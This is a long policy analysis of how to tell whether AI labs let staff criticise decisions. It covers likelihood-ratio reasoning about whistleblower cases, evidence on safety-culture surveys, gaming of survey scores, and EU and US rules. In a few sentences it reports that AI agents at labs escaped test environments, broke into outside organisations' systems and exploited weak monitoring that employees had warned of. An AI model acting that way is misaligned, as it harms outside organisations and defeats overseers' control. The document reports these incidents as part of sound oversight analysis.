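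*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. With that many sources, the report is unlikely to rest on one person's grudge. But two dozen people are only about half a percent of Anthropic's workforce alone, and some of the sources worked at neither company. The story is good evidence that the debates exist, but it gives little indication of how many employees share the fear.

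Both companies answered her with examples of caution. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. An employee's objection could have prompted either step, which would count in that company's favour, but neither company told her that one had.

### How far an event should change an opinion

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly an event favours one explanation over another. Here, call a lab "open" if it meets the four conditions and "closed" if it doesn't. The ratio is the probability of the event at an open lab divided by its probability at a closed one, and it changes the odds like this:

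odds of openness afterwards = odds of openness before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of current staff publishing a critical letter in a given year is 0.3 at an open lab and 0.2 at a closed one, because frightened staff are less willing to sign. The probability of a disputed dismissal is 0.05 at an open lab and 0.2 at a closed one. If the two events are independent at each kind of lab, an observer who starts by assuming a 50% chance that the lab is open would reach the following conclusions.

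| What happened | At an open lab | At a closed lab | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the lab is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A staff letter | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 60% |
| A disputed dismissal | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Both | 0.015 | 0.04 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Neither | 0.665 | 0.64 | 1.04 | 51% |

For the case with both events, the odds are 1 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, which is a probability of about 27% (0.375 / 1.375). The last row covers a year with no letter and no disputed dismissal. The absence of a letter counts slightly against openness and the absence of a disputed dismissal counts slightly in favour, so a quiet year barely changes the observer's estimate.

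In practice, the events are rarely independent. If colleagues write the letter to protest the dismissal, and would be equally likely to do so at either kind of lab, the letter adds no information and the answer is 20%. Signing a letter is also not always an act of dissent. Anthropic's chief executive signed the July statement on slowing AI development, so his employees could sign it without opposing him, and its likelihood ratio at Anthropic is probably close to 1.

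Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the result is sensitive to them and to the starting opinion. If a disputed dismissal had a probability of 0.1 at a closed lab instead of 0.2, then after both events the chance that the lab is open would be 43%. With the original 0.2, someone who began 80% sure that the lab was open would still be 60% sure after both events. The calculation therefore can't settle an argument between a lab's admirers and its detractors, but working through it requires them to say which figure they disagree about.

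### Disputes that never become public

Larger companies have more disputes. If each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a dismissal that looks like retaliation, a lab with 5,000 employees has a 99% chance of at least one such case in a given year, and a lab with 500 has a 39% chance. This difference comes from size alone, so an observer should compare rates per employee rather than ask whether any case has occurred.

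Press attention distorts the counts further. AIWI collected 16 cases in which insiders anonymously told journalists about their concerns between March 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI accounts for six of them and xAI for five. Those totals may reflect worse conditions at the two companies, but they may also reflect how many reporters cover them and how many of their staff know a journalist. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate the accounts.

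Legal settlements can keep the worst cases from becoming public. In the invented example, a disputed dismissal is four times as likely at a closed lab. But if closed labs pay three in four of the people they dismiss to keep quiet, the public hears of such a case with probability 0.05 at either kind of lab. A publicised dismissal would then be no evidence of whether a lab is closed. Even when a dispute becomes public, confidentiality duties stop a critic from publishing the test result that proves her point and the company from publishing the document it accuses her of mishandling.

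The largest gap in this evidence is probably criticism that worked, because a successful critic has little reason to tell a journalist. Suppose staff at one lab raise 100 serious objections and managers resolve 95, while staff at another raise 20 and managers resolve 15. If everyone whose objection failed goes to the press, newspapers will carry five stories about each lab, although the first failed to resolve 5% of objections and the second 25%. In the week that Robinson resigned, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that had failed the company's safety tests. Someone inside may have had to argue hard for that decision, or it may have been automatic.

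Lists of known whistleblowers can also overstate how often whistleblowing works. AIWI found that in all six of its cases with a named insider, the person tried internal channels first and the company later changed something. But people whose warnings changed nothing are less likely to become well known, and AIWI selected its 22 cases from more than 70.

### Details that would make a case informative

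A dated internal objection, together with the company's written answer, would add the most to any of these stories. For the warning about monitoring at OpenAI, the two documents would show whether the employees had identified the weakness that the agents later exploited, whether the executives gave any reason besides the schedule, and whether the reply came in time to change the tests.

To judge whether a dismissal was retaliation for criticism, it helps to know which rule the company says the employee broke and how it treated others who broke it. If many OpenAI employees kept access to inboxes they no longer needed, and only an outspoken one lost her job over it, the explanation looks like a pretext. Her claim of retaliation becomes less plausible if the company had previously fired uncritical employees for the same conduct. The date the investigation began also matters, because an investigation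 opened before the employee spoke out can hardly have been retaliation.

The details of a dismissal can matter more than the dismissal itself. Suppose a closed lab has a 0.2 probability of a disputed dismissal, made up of 0.15 for one where the documents point to a pretext and 0.05 for one where they support the company. At an open lab, the total probability is 0.05, with 0.01 for a pretext and 0.04 for support for the company. If nothing else is known, a disputed dismissal lowers the chance that the lab is open from 50% to 20%. If the documents point to a pretext, the chance is about 6%, and if they support the company, it is about 44%.

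It also helps to know how much stock a critic holds in the company. 爱范儿 reports that after Robinson's essay, some people online demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company over conscience disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. The request is reasonable, but the answers may not favour the sceptics. Criticism is more credible when it comes from someone who still holds shares, because they are criticising at their own expense. A critic who has sold everything has little money at risk, and may have stayed silent until the sale.

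A lab can't always publish the documents, since some would expose security flaws and others would identify colleagues. It could instead let someone both sides accept read the objection, the lab's answer and the disciplinary file. That person could report whether the lab answered the objection and whether it applied the same rule to everyone.

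## Whether survey scores predict behaviour, and what happens when they become targets

If 80% of one lab's staff say they can criticise decisions without fear, and 60% say so at another, a regulator will want to know whether the first lab handles warnings better. No published study seems to have tested this at AI labs, but researchers in other industries have compared similar scores with job performance, accidents and harm to patients. They usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two measures are unrelated. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which is 9% for a correlation of 0.3.

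### Psychological safety and performance

*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) pooled 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. After a correction for imprecise questionnaires, individuals' psychological safety correlated at 0.43 with task performance and at 0.31 with voice, the outcome closest to criticising a decision. For groups, the correlation with task performance was 0.29.

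These averages probably overstate the link. For individual task performance, the average correlation was 0.54 in published studies and 0.19 in unpublished ones, so journals may have preferred studies that found strong correlations. The correlation was 0.40 when someone such as a manager rated performance, but 0.07 with objective measures. That gap may be less reliable than it looks, because the paper also reports a regression that adjusts for other differences between studies, and its coefficient points in the opposite direction. For groups, the kind of measure made no significant difference.

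Correlations also rise when the same people provide both ratings. Suppose mood accounts for 30% of the variation in how safe staff say they feel, and for 30% of the variation in how well they say they perform. The two ratings will then correlate at 0.3 even if safety and performance are unrelated. Frazier and colleagues found signs of this effect, with psychological safety correlating at 0.45 with good relations with leaders when one person rated both, and at 0.29 when different people did. Causation could also run from performance to safety, because teams that perform well get praise, which makes people feel safe.

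Newer reviews have found little to fill the gap. Psych Safety's *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* summarises the 2024 preprint by Liu and colleagues, which covered 504,136 people and found very little evidence that the scales relate to any outside criterion. *Psychological safety and patient safety* searched eight databases for studies with objective patient outcomes and found nine eligible papers. *The limits of psychological safety* presents five studies suggesting that very high psychological safety can worsen performance on routine tasks, though collective accountability can soften the effect. At a lab, routine tasks would include running a standard safety checklist, but not noticing what the checklist leaves out.

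### Safety culture at nuclear plants

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) avoided most of the same-source problem by comparing staff answers with official records. In the summer of 2010, 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of the total, completed a safety culture survey. The researchers compared each site's average with 11 measures for 2010 and 2011 from the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body.

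Sites with higher scores did significantly better on six measures in the same year and seven in the next. They had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns, with a correlation of −0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011. With only 63 sites, the 95% confidence interval for the 2011 figure runs from about −0.49 to −0.02, so the true correlation could be substantial or close to zero.

The questions on willingness to raise concerns predicted less than the survey as a whole, correlating significantly with only three of the 11 measures in each year. Questions on "questioning attitude", such as whether staff promptly report conditions that could affect safety, better predicted how many people took concerns to the NRC. More people did so where staff gave low ratings on these questions (correlations of −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011). Morrow and colleagues suggest that these people may have less confidence in their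 employer's own processes. But the same workforce made the reports and answered the survey, so general discontent could explain both the reports and the low ratings.

Although the 2011 outcomes came after the survey, causation could still run backwards. A plant with many shutdowns in 2010 might have gloomier staff that summer and still have the same faulty equipment in 2011. A partial correlation removes the influence of the earlier year:

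(r_c2 − r_c1 × r_12) / √[(1 − r_c1²) × (1 − r_12²)]

Here r_c1 and r_c2 are the culture score's correlations with shutdowns in the first and second years, and r_12 is the correlation between shutdowns in the two years. The predictive correlation would shrink from −0.27 to −0.18 if r_12 were 0.3 (an invented figure), and to −0.06 if r_12 were 0.6.

Some scales fail to distinguish between groups that should differ, which is an easier test than predicting behaviour. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* reports that a scale designed to measure safety culture failed this test at one plant.

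### Safety climate and accidents

Accidents lower staff's opinion of their employer's safety, so a study that counts last year's accidents and surveys staff today can mistake a consequence for a cause. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them afterwards. For groups and organisations, safety climate scores correlated at −0.29 with earlier injuries and −0.24 with later ones, so they reflected past injuries at least as well as they predicted new ones. Predictions were weaker in studies that counted injuries over longer periods, which suggests that a yearly survey may predict poorly at a fast-changing lab.

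Other meta-analyses give different figures, partly because they combine different kinds of study. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, found a correlation of −0.39 for organisational climate, but from only six studies and without separating the two directions. Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2018), in *Safety climate and safety outcomes*, pooled 120 samples of individual employees and found only −0.14 for accidents and injuries. The correlation was about 0.13 closer to zero when the accidents came after the survey, so climate scores barely predicted later accidents. The correlation with safe behaviour was much stronger, at 0.49, but workers often report that behaviour themselves.

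Poor records may also hide a real link between safety climate and accidents. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, for reasons that include fear of discipline and of losing incentives. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* cites research linking a poorer climate to more under-reporting. Accident counts can therefore mislead in the same way as the counts of drug errors in Edmondson's hospital units.

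A rising score is not proof of better behaviour either. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* describes a study that surveyed manufacturing employees at the start of a safety programme and again a year later. The size of the change in their scores did not necessarily match the change in how safely they worked.

### Culture scores and harm to patients

Vikan, Haugen and colleagues (2023), in *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, reviewed 34 studies, nearly all from hospitals. In 76% of them, higher culture scores went with less harm to patients. But a study could count as positive even if only some parts of the survey were related to some kinds of harm. If a researcher tests 12 parts of a questionnaire against one kind of harm, and the tests are independent, the chance of finding at least one significant result in the expected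 direction by luck alone is 26%. With seven kinds of harm, it is 88%.

Only 15% of the studies measured harm entirely after the survey, and 21% relied on nurses' own estimates of it. In *The relationship between patient safety culture and patient safety competency*, for example, Hafezi, Babaii and colleagues (2022) gave 338 nurses in Iran questionnaires on both culture and adverse events. A nurse who is unhappy at work might rate the culture worse and also report more adverse events. A 2013 meta-analysis, which Vikan and colleagues also cite, pooled ten studies and found no significant association.

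In one study in the review, safety climate scores across 52 American hospitals were unrelated to deaths or complications after surgery, but hospitals with better communication and collaboration with doctors had fewer complications. In another, covering 62 emergency departments, those with higher scores did not have less preventable harm, but their staff intercepted more near misses. Both results fit the idea that a warning helps only if it reaches someone who acts on it. Some studies also found that nurses' and doctors' scores tracked harm more closely than managers' scores did, which is another reason to report the answers of a lab's safety evaluators separately.

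### Testing the scores at AI labs

If the true correlation at AI labs were −0.3, about what the better studies of whole organisations found, a study of nine labs (the number in the AI Safety Index) could easily find anything from −0.80 to 0.45. Researchers would need about 85 labs for an 80% chance of detecting the link. Small samples can also produce very strong correlations. One study in Vikan and colleagues' review covered seven hospitals and found a correlation of −0.96 between teamwork across units and infections after colon surgery.

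Severe failures are too rare to be a good test of whether survey scores predict behaviour. If four labs that treat critics well each had a 5% chance of a severe incident per year, and four that treat them badly each had a 10% chance, there would be a 39% chance that the second group had no more incidents than the first over five years. People would also argue over which events count, since a lab that tests its models thoroughly will discover more dangerous behaviour than one that barely tests them.

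More frequent events closer to the handling of criticism would make a better test.

| Outcome | What to expect at a lab with a high score | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws that emerge after a release | Few that staff had raised beforehand without getting a reasoned answer | Hindsight makes a vague comment look like a warning |
| Time from a warning to a fix or a reasoned refusal | Short, and over before the release | Trivial warnings can dominate the average |
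| Concerns that staff take to regulators or journalists | Few per 1,000 staff | Legal protection and press interest also affect the number |
| Drills in which an auditor plants an error in a test report | Staff report the error and an executive acts on it | Staff may learn to recognise the drills |

For the first outcome, reviewers could sort flaws into four groups: those nobody raised, those that were raised but never reached an executive, those that got no proper answer, and those that got an answer that turned out to be wrong. To limit hindsight bias, they should classify comments on a random sample of releases before learning which flaws emerged.

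Researchers could partly overcome the shortage of labs by comparing teams. Twenty teams at each of eight labs would provide 160 data points, although teams at the same lab share executives and so aren't fully independent. Such a study could show whether a team's score predicts how many of its concerns it raises, but it would reveal little about how well those executives listen. A lab could also follow its own scores over time, as EFCOG's *Interpretive Guide* (2023) describes for a contractor that surveyed its staff in 2017 and 2020 and compared the results with its performance indicators. With only two surveys, however, almost any two steady trends will match, so a match is weak evidence that scores predict behaviour.

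The surveys would still have some value after a null result. A board should want to know if 40% of evaluators say they fear retaliation, whether or not that fear predicts an accident.

### How scores degrade under pressure

A survey score that predicts behaviour when little depends on it may stop doing so once it affects bonuses, recruitment or regulation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

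Public services offer documented cases of measures being distorted when they were used as targets. In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found about 1,700 veterans in Phoenix who were waiting for a primary care appointment but were not on the official waiting list. As a result, the health system's leaders had understated waiting times in a performance appraisal that counted towards awards and pay rises. Surveys are vulnerable too. In 2008, lecturers at Kingston University in London were recorded urging psychology students to give good answers in the National Student Survey, saying that a poor ranking would hurt the students' job prospects.

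Staff who own stock in a lab might give favourable survey answers without any prompting from managers, because they already have a reason to protect the company's reputation. A manager who mentions before a survey that the team's bonus depends on the results gives them another reason.

Changing the survey questions to raise a score is less visible than coaching staff. In the nuclear survey, statements about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaged 6.54 out of 7. Statements about management's commitment, including whether the site routinely rewards people for reporting safety issues, averaged 5.07. The responsibility scores were unrelated to most of the performance measures, while the management scores were among the better predictors. A lab that replaced questions about its executives with questions about employees' own responsibility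 would thus get a higher but less informative score.

Companies can also choose which results to publish, as Boeing's chief executive did when he answered a question about undue pressure with a more flattering figure from the same survey. Where one good survey is enough, as it is for the Future of Life Institute's 70% threshold, a lab that surveys more often is also more likely to pass by chance. If 66% of a large lab's staff feel safe to raise concerns and the lab surveys a random 300 of them each quarter, a single survey has about an 8% chance of reaching the threshold, but the chance that at least one of four does is about 28%. The threshold itself has little basis in evidence, since Morrow and colleagues note that nobody has established a score that separates healthy safety cultures from unhealthy ones.

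A lab can also choose when to run its survey. Staff will probably report being happier in the week after a stock market flotation than in the week after a disputed dismissal. One nuclear site asked to skip the 2010 survey because it was already running another to prepare for a review. That seems a good reason, but a lab allowed to postpone its survey for such reasons could always find one.

Finally, a company can deliberately raise its score by removing unhappy employees, whose resignations can also raise it. Suppose 700 of a lab's 1,000 employees answer favourably, but only 30 of the 100 people in one division do. Moving that division to a contractor raises the score from 70% to 74%.

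### Protecting the score

The nuclear industry shows that competitors will hand a survey to a shared outside body, in its case INPO, which owns the data. Researchers drew about 100 names at random from each site's personnel list, which included long-term contractors, so managers could not choose the respondents or exclude people by changing their contracts. This doesn't prevent coaching, though, and Morrow and colleagues did not test whether it made answers more honest. In an AI equivalent, labs would give up some control over sensitive data, and the organisers would have to decide whether to compare labs by name, which AIWI's survey doesn't do.

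Keeping a core set of questions the same in every survey prevents a lab from dropping the ones that produce embarrassing results. The core should favour questions that divide opinion, because a question that nearly everybody answers favourably can't distinguish between labs. But managers learn the repeated questions and can prepare staff for them, so the outside body should add a few new ones each time. The outside body should also choose the survey dates and commit in advance to publishing every result or none.

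It would be sensible for a lab's core survey to mix general questions with ones tailored to AI. Jiang and colleagues found that industry-specific questionnaires predicted safe behaviour better than general ones (0.53 against 0.47), but general questionnaires predicted errors, near misses and similar events better (−0.32 against −0.09). Those questionnaires measured safety climate, and the difference may not hold for questions about how critics are treated.

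Using several measures at once makes manipulation harder. A manager can coach a team before a survey, but to manipulate the other measures would also have to falsify the case log and keep staff from contacting regulators. If survey scores rise by ten points while reports to outsiders double, somebody should investigate. Averaging the measures into one number would lose this advantage, because a lab could then offset poor treatment of critics with good results elsewhere. Using several measures also takes more staff time and means protecting more data about individuals.

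Keeping managers' bonuses separate from the score removes the most direct incentive to distort it. The injury audit and the Phoenix waiting lists support this separation, although neither involved a culture survey. But managers with no stake in the result may ignore it. Instead of tying bonuses to the score, a lab could require each executive to publish an answer to the survey's main criticisms within a month, and let the board judge the quality of the answers.

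### Asking without acting

Some people worry that a survey does harm if nothing follows from it, because staff conclude that speaking up is pointless and say less next time. Morrison and Milliken also describe futility as a cause of silence. The best direct support comes from de Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012), who studied "pseudo voice" in Dutch health care, where managers invite opinions they don't intend to consider. Employees who perceived this spoke up less, and their teams had more conflict. But the study was a survey, so employees who had already withdrawn may have taken a more cynical view of their managers.

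By contrast, *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) suggests that being asked for an opinion has some value even when it can't influence the decision. In its experiment, students worked towards a goal that the experimenter set. Those who could give their opinion only after the goal was set thought the process fairer than those who had no say, though less fair than those who gave their opinion beforehand. But the students took part in one brief experiment, whereas lab employees can watch executives ignore the same complaint year after year.

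The NRC's experience shows that repeated surveys don't by themselves stop staff from fearing reprisals. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017), numerous surveys had found an unacceptably high share of the agency's staff afraid of reprisals. We can't tell whether the surveys made staff less willing to speak up, because there was no comparable agency that did not survey its staff.

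A lab could test the effect of slow replies by randomly choosing half of its teams to receive a written reply to their criticisms within two weeks, while the other half wait three months. If the second half then raise a smaller share of their concerns or skip the next survey more often, slow replies probably discourage them. Because the delay has a downside, the lab should exclude urgent safety concerns from the experiment and answer those at once.

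## Whether AI labs will adopt such measurement

None of the leading AI labs appears to have published a survey of whether its staff can criticise it without fear, and neither the EU's rules nor the American state laws on advanced AI clearly require one. Labs have more reason to worry that somebody may use the result against them than to worry about the staff time a survey would take. If 5,000 employees each spend five minutes on a questionnaire, the lab loses about 417 hours of work, less than three months of one person's time.

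### Five levels of adoption

A lab could adopt such measurement to different degrees:

1. It surveys its staff about how it handles criticism.
2. It reports the result to its board.
3. It gives the result to a regulator.
4. It publishes the result.
5. It lets outsiders run the survey or verify the result.

A lab can skip levels. If it hired a contractor to run the survey and showed the result only to managers, it would reach levels 1 and 5 but none in between. It therefore makes sense to record each level separately. (AIWI's Levels 0 to 2 are a different scale, for how much a company publishes about its whistleblowing system.)

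Outsiders can check level 4 by looking for the publication. A lab can reach levels 1 to 3 without anyone outside the company and the regulator knowing, so a lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

### Where the labs stand

The evidence behind the July 2026 AI Safety Index included no staff survey for any of its nine companies. For level 4, this is fairly good evidence that none had published one, but it doesn't show whether any had reached levels 1 to 3. Large employers commonly survey their staff, so several labs have probably asked at least one question about speaking up. AIWI's independent survey doesn't count as adoption by the labs because it runs without their help.

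The labs' safety frameworks offer some indirect evidence. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared these frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table combines that comparison with the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

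| Lab | Signed the Code's safety chapter | What its framework offered staff in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Anonymous reports of breaches, and no non-disparagement clauses that could discourage safety concerns |
| OpenAI | Yes | Reports under its Raising Concerns Policy, and access to summaries of safety test results |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | No mention of internal reporting or retaliation |
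| xAI | Yes, but not the other two chapters | Reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety |
| Meta | No | No mention of internal reporting or retaliation |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Not on the list | No framework found |

Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral have also signed. A company whose framework doesn't mention reporting may still have a reporting channel described elsewhere, as Google does. Some frameworks, including Anthropic's, have since changed.

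xAI has said that it intends to publish results from its employee survey on AI progress, possibly with redactions. If it does, it could reach level 4 by adding one question about criticism of the company.

### The EU Code of Practice

The most relevant rule is Measure 8.3 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models, take a balanced approach to them. The measure then gives seven examples of indicators of such a culture:

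- leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff;
- staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- the people who assess risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking;
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework;
- staff actively use internal channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports;
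- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year;
- the company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

The text joins its examples with "and/or", so a signatory can cite some of them and omit the survey. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, lists several of the other examples as requirements for signatories. That goes further than the text, which requires a healthy culture but lets the company choose how to show it.

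The survey indicator also has weaknesses as a measurement. It covers whether staff are comfortable raising concerns, but not whether anyone answers them. It sets no minimum score or response rate and doesn't say who should run the survey. Two of its three parts test whether staff know the channels and the framework, but staff can know a channel and still fear using it, as at Boeing. Only a good survey result satisfies the indicator, so a lab whose survey went badly could leave it out and rely on the other six examples.

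The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, explains how to interpret this part of the Code. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which covers who is responsible for which risks, because that measure most needs clarification. It sets priorities for implementing each measure but discusses Measure 8.3 in less depth. It still describes Measure 8.3 as a duty to promote a healthy risk culture, so there is no sign that an amendment has made surveys compulsory. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years. If the Commission follows that schedule, the first review would come around July 2027.

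### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office can request information and access to models, require companies to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

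The AI Office could use the Code to obtain survey results. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions that form part of their risk assessment and mitigation, and provide this information on request to show that they follow the Code. The Code's glossary counts governance, including Commitment 8, as a form of mitigation. If a lab cites a survey to the AI Office as proof that its culture is healthy, the office can reasonably ask for the questions, the response rate and the results. The public may never learn of the survey, because signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

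The AI Act still applies to companies that haven't signed the Code. Kodama and Chen explain that a company such as Meta has to show by other adequate means that it complies. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such companies compare their measures with those in the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information than signatories.

So far, culture doesn't seem to be a priority. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. It prefers to start with technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers if those aren't enough. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a July meeting where the AI Office and signatories discussed how to monitor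 models after release, what a lab may do when a competitor releases an unsafe system, and copyright. Risk culture isn't among the topics CADE lists.

The incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems could change this. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test environment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission was questioning both companies. Two OpenAI employees had reportedly warned of weak monitoring. If the investigators ask whether staff gave such warnings, they will be examining how the company handles criticism.

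### American state laws

California, Illinois and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models. The California and Illinois laws require large developers to give certain staff an anonymous reporting channel, but none of the three requires a survey.

| Rule | Anonymous internal channel | Updates to the person who reported | Who in the company sees the reports | Staff survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
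| EU Code, Measure 8.3 | Active channels are an example | Not specified | Not specified | An example |
| California, SB 53 | Required | Monthly | Officers and directors, quarterly | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Required | Monthly | Officers and directors, quarterly | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not required | Not required | Not specified | Not required |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. It gives employees responsible for assessing or managing risk a channel to report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses nearly the same terms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois channel as stronger than California's, but California already requires the same monthly updates. Illinois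 employees can also use the attorney general's workplace hotline.

New York originally planned for its frontier AI law to protect employees who report safety concerns and to require annual audits, but amendments signed in March 2026 removed both, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York could ask labs for survey results without passing another law.

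Directors cannot tell how a lab treats criticism from a reporting channel alone. If 200 employees can use the channel and they file reports at the rate of the median organisation in NAVEX's hotline data, 1.65 per 100 employees a year, the lab should expect about 3.3 reports a year, or 0.83 per quarter. If reports arrive independently, the chance of a quarter with none is e^(−0.83), or about 44%. Directors would therefore often see quarters with no reports even if staff used the channel normally, and they would need a survey to find out whether fear was the cause.

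Like Anthropic's channel for policy breaches, these channels don't cover much ordinary criticism, such as an objection to a legal but unwise release or to a military contract. The monthly update describes the investigation and the company's actions to the person who filed the report, but it doesn't have to address her reasons.

### Promises in safety frameworks

The state laws could still make a yearly staff survey binding if a lab promised one in its published framework. Kodama and Chen note that California's law requires a large developer to comply with its own framework or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

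In Illinois, if a large developer's framework promised a survey, an independent auditor would have to check that the developer ran it. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year to examine whether they comply with the part of the law that covers frameworks, including the duty to follow their own. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor doesn't have to examine the anonymous channel, which another part of the law covers, and the law's list of civil penalties doesn't mention the channel either.

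METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, shows what such a promise might look like. It turns the Code's examples into commitments, including one to survey staff regularly and anonymously. Outside experts would also answer a list of questions at least every quarter, including one about internal transparency and whistleblowing protections. Employees could comment anonymously on the resulting report, which would then go to the board and relevant government bodies. This would be close to levels 2, 3 and 5, although the experts wouldn't have to base their answer on a survey. METR says the document doesn't represent its recommendations.

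The imaginary developer commits to surveying staff "and finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns", but no company can guarantee how its employees will answer, and a lab's lawyers would probably notice this flaw. If the sentence is taken literally, a lab that copied it would break its own framework whenever the result was bad, which would give managers a reason to coach staff or avoid the survey. A better commitment would be to run the survey on a fixed date and send the board the full result, whatever it is.

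A lab that promises to survey its staff can also choose which document to put the promise in. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's law, and says that its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The promise would be legally enforceable in the framework, but in the policy it would depend mostly on Anthropic's goodwill.

### How other industries came to adopt surveys

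Hospitals, British banks and American nuclear operators all adopted shared culture surveys after a shock. The starting dates below are debatable, because reforms in these industries had several causes, and some organisations had surveyed their own staff earlier.

| Industry | Shock | Shared survey | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hospitals | *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report on deaths from medical errors | AHRQ released its hospital survey in 2004 | 5 years |
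| British banks | The 2012 scandal over rigged interest rates | The Banking Standards Board, which the industry funded, began surveying member firms in 2016 | 4 years |
| American nuclear plants | Severe corrosion found at the Davis-Besse reactor in 2002 | A 2010 survey covered 63 sites | 8 years |

The hospital, banking and nuclear industries have all used shared staff surveys without showing the public how each company scored. Twenty years after AHRQ's survey came out, its report covered only about 7% of American hospitals, though others may have surveyed their staff without submitting the results. The Banking Standards Board published results for the industry as a whole but gave each bank its own results privately. In the nuclear industry, INPO owned the data. AI labs would probably want a similar arrangement.

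These delays allow a rough estimate of how soon AI labs might adopt a shared survey. The three industries waited 17 years in total and produced three surveys, a rate r of 3/17, or about 0.18 per year. If that rate is constant, the chance of adoption within t years is

1 − e^(−r × t)

The period from early December 2026 to the end of 2028 is about 2.07 years, which gives 31%. But if the nuclear delay starts with the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and the banking delay with the 2008 financial crisis, the total wait becomes 44 years and the result falls to 13%.

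Both figures are too high, because the table contains only industries that eventually adopted a survey. If only one in three industries with comparable scandals ever adopts one, the range becomes roughly 4–10%. Adoption could be more likely among AI labs because they could copy existing questionnaires and there are few companies to persuade. The group of signatories that meets the AI Office could also discuss a joint survey without creating a new organisation.

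### Reasons to survey and publish

Regulation gives labs a reason to survey staff but a much weaker one to publish the result. A survey is a cheap way to support a claim that the lab follows Measure 8.3, and the lab can send the result to the AI Office in confidence. Labs have also supported laws with related duties. Anthropic endorsed California's law, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the one in Illinois. But supporting a reporting channel is easier than publishing a score, because journalists can compare a score with a competitor's.

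A stock market listing could make a lab more or less likely to measure how much its culture values criticism. Investors may want evidence that bad news reaches the board before it reaches the press. But shareholders could sue if a company advertised an open culture and its own survey contradicted this. A cautious company might therefore publish nothing, or survey staff with vague questions.

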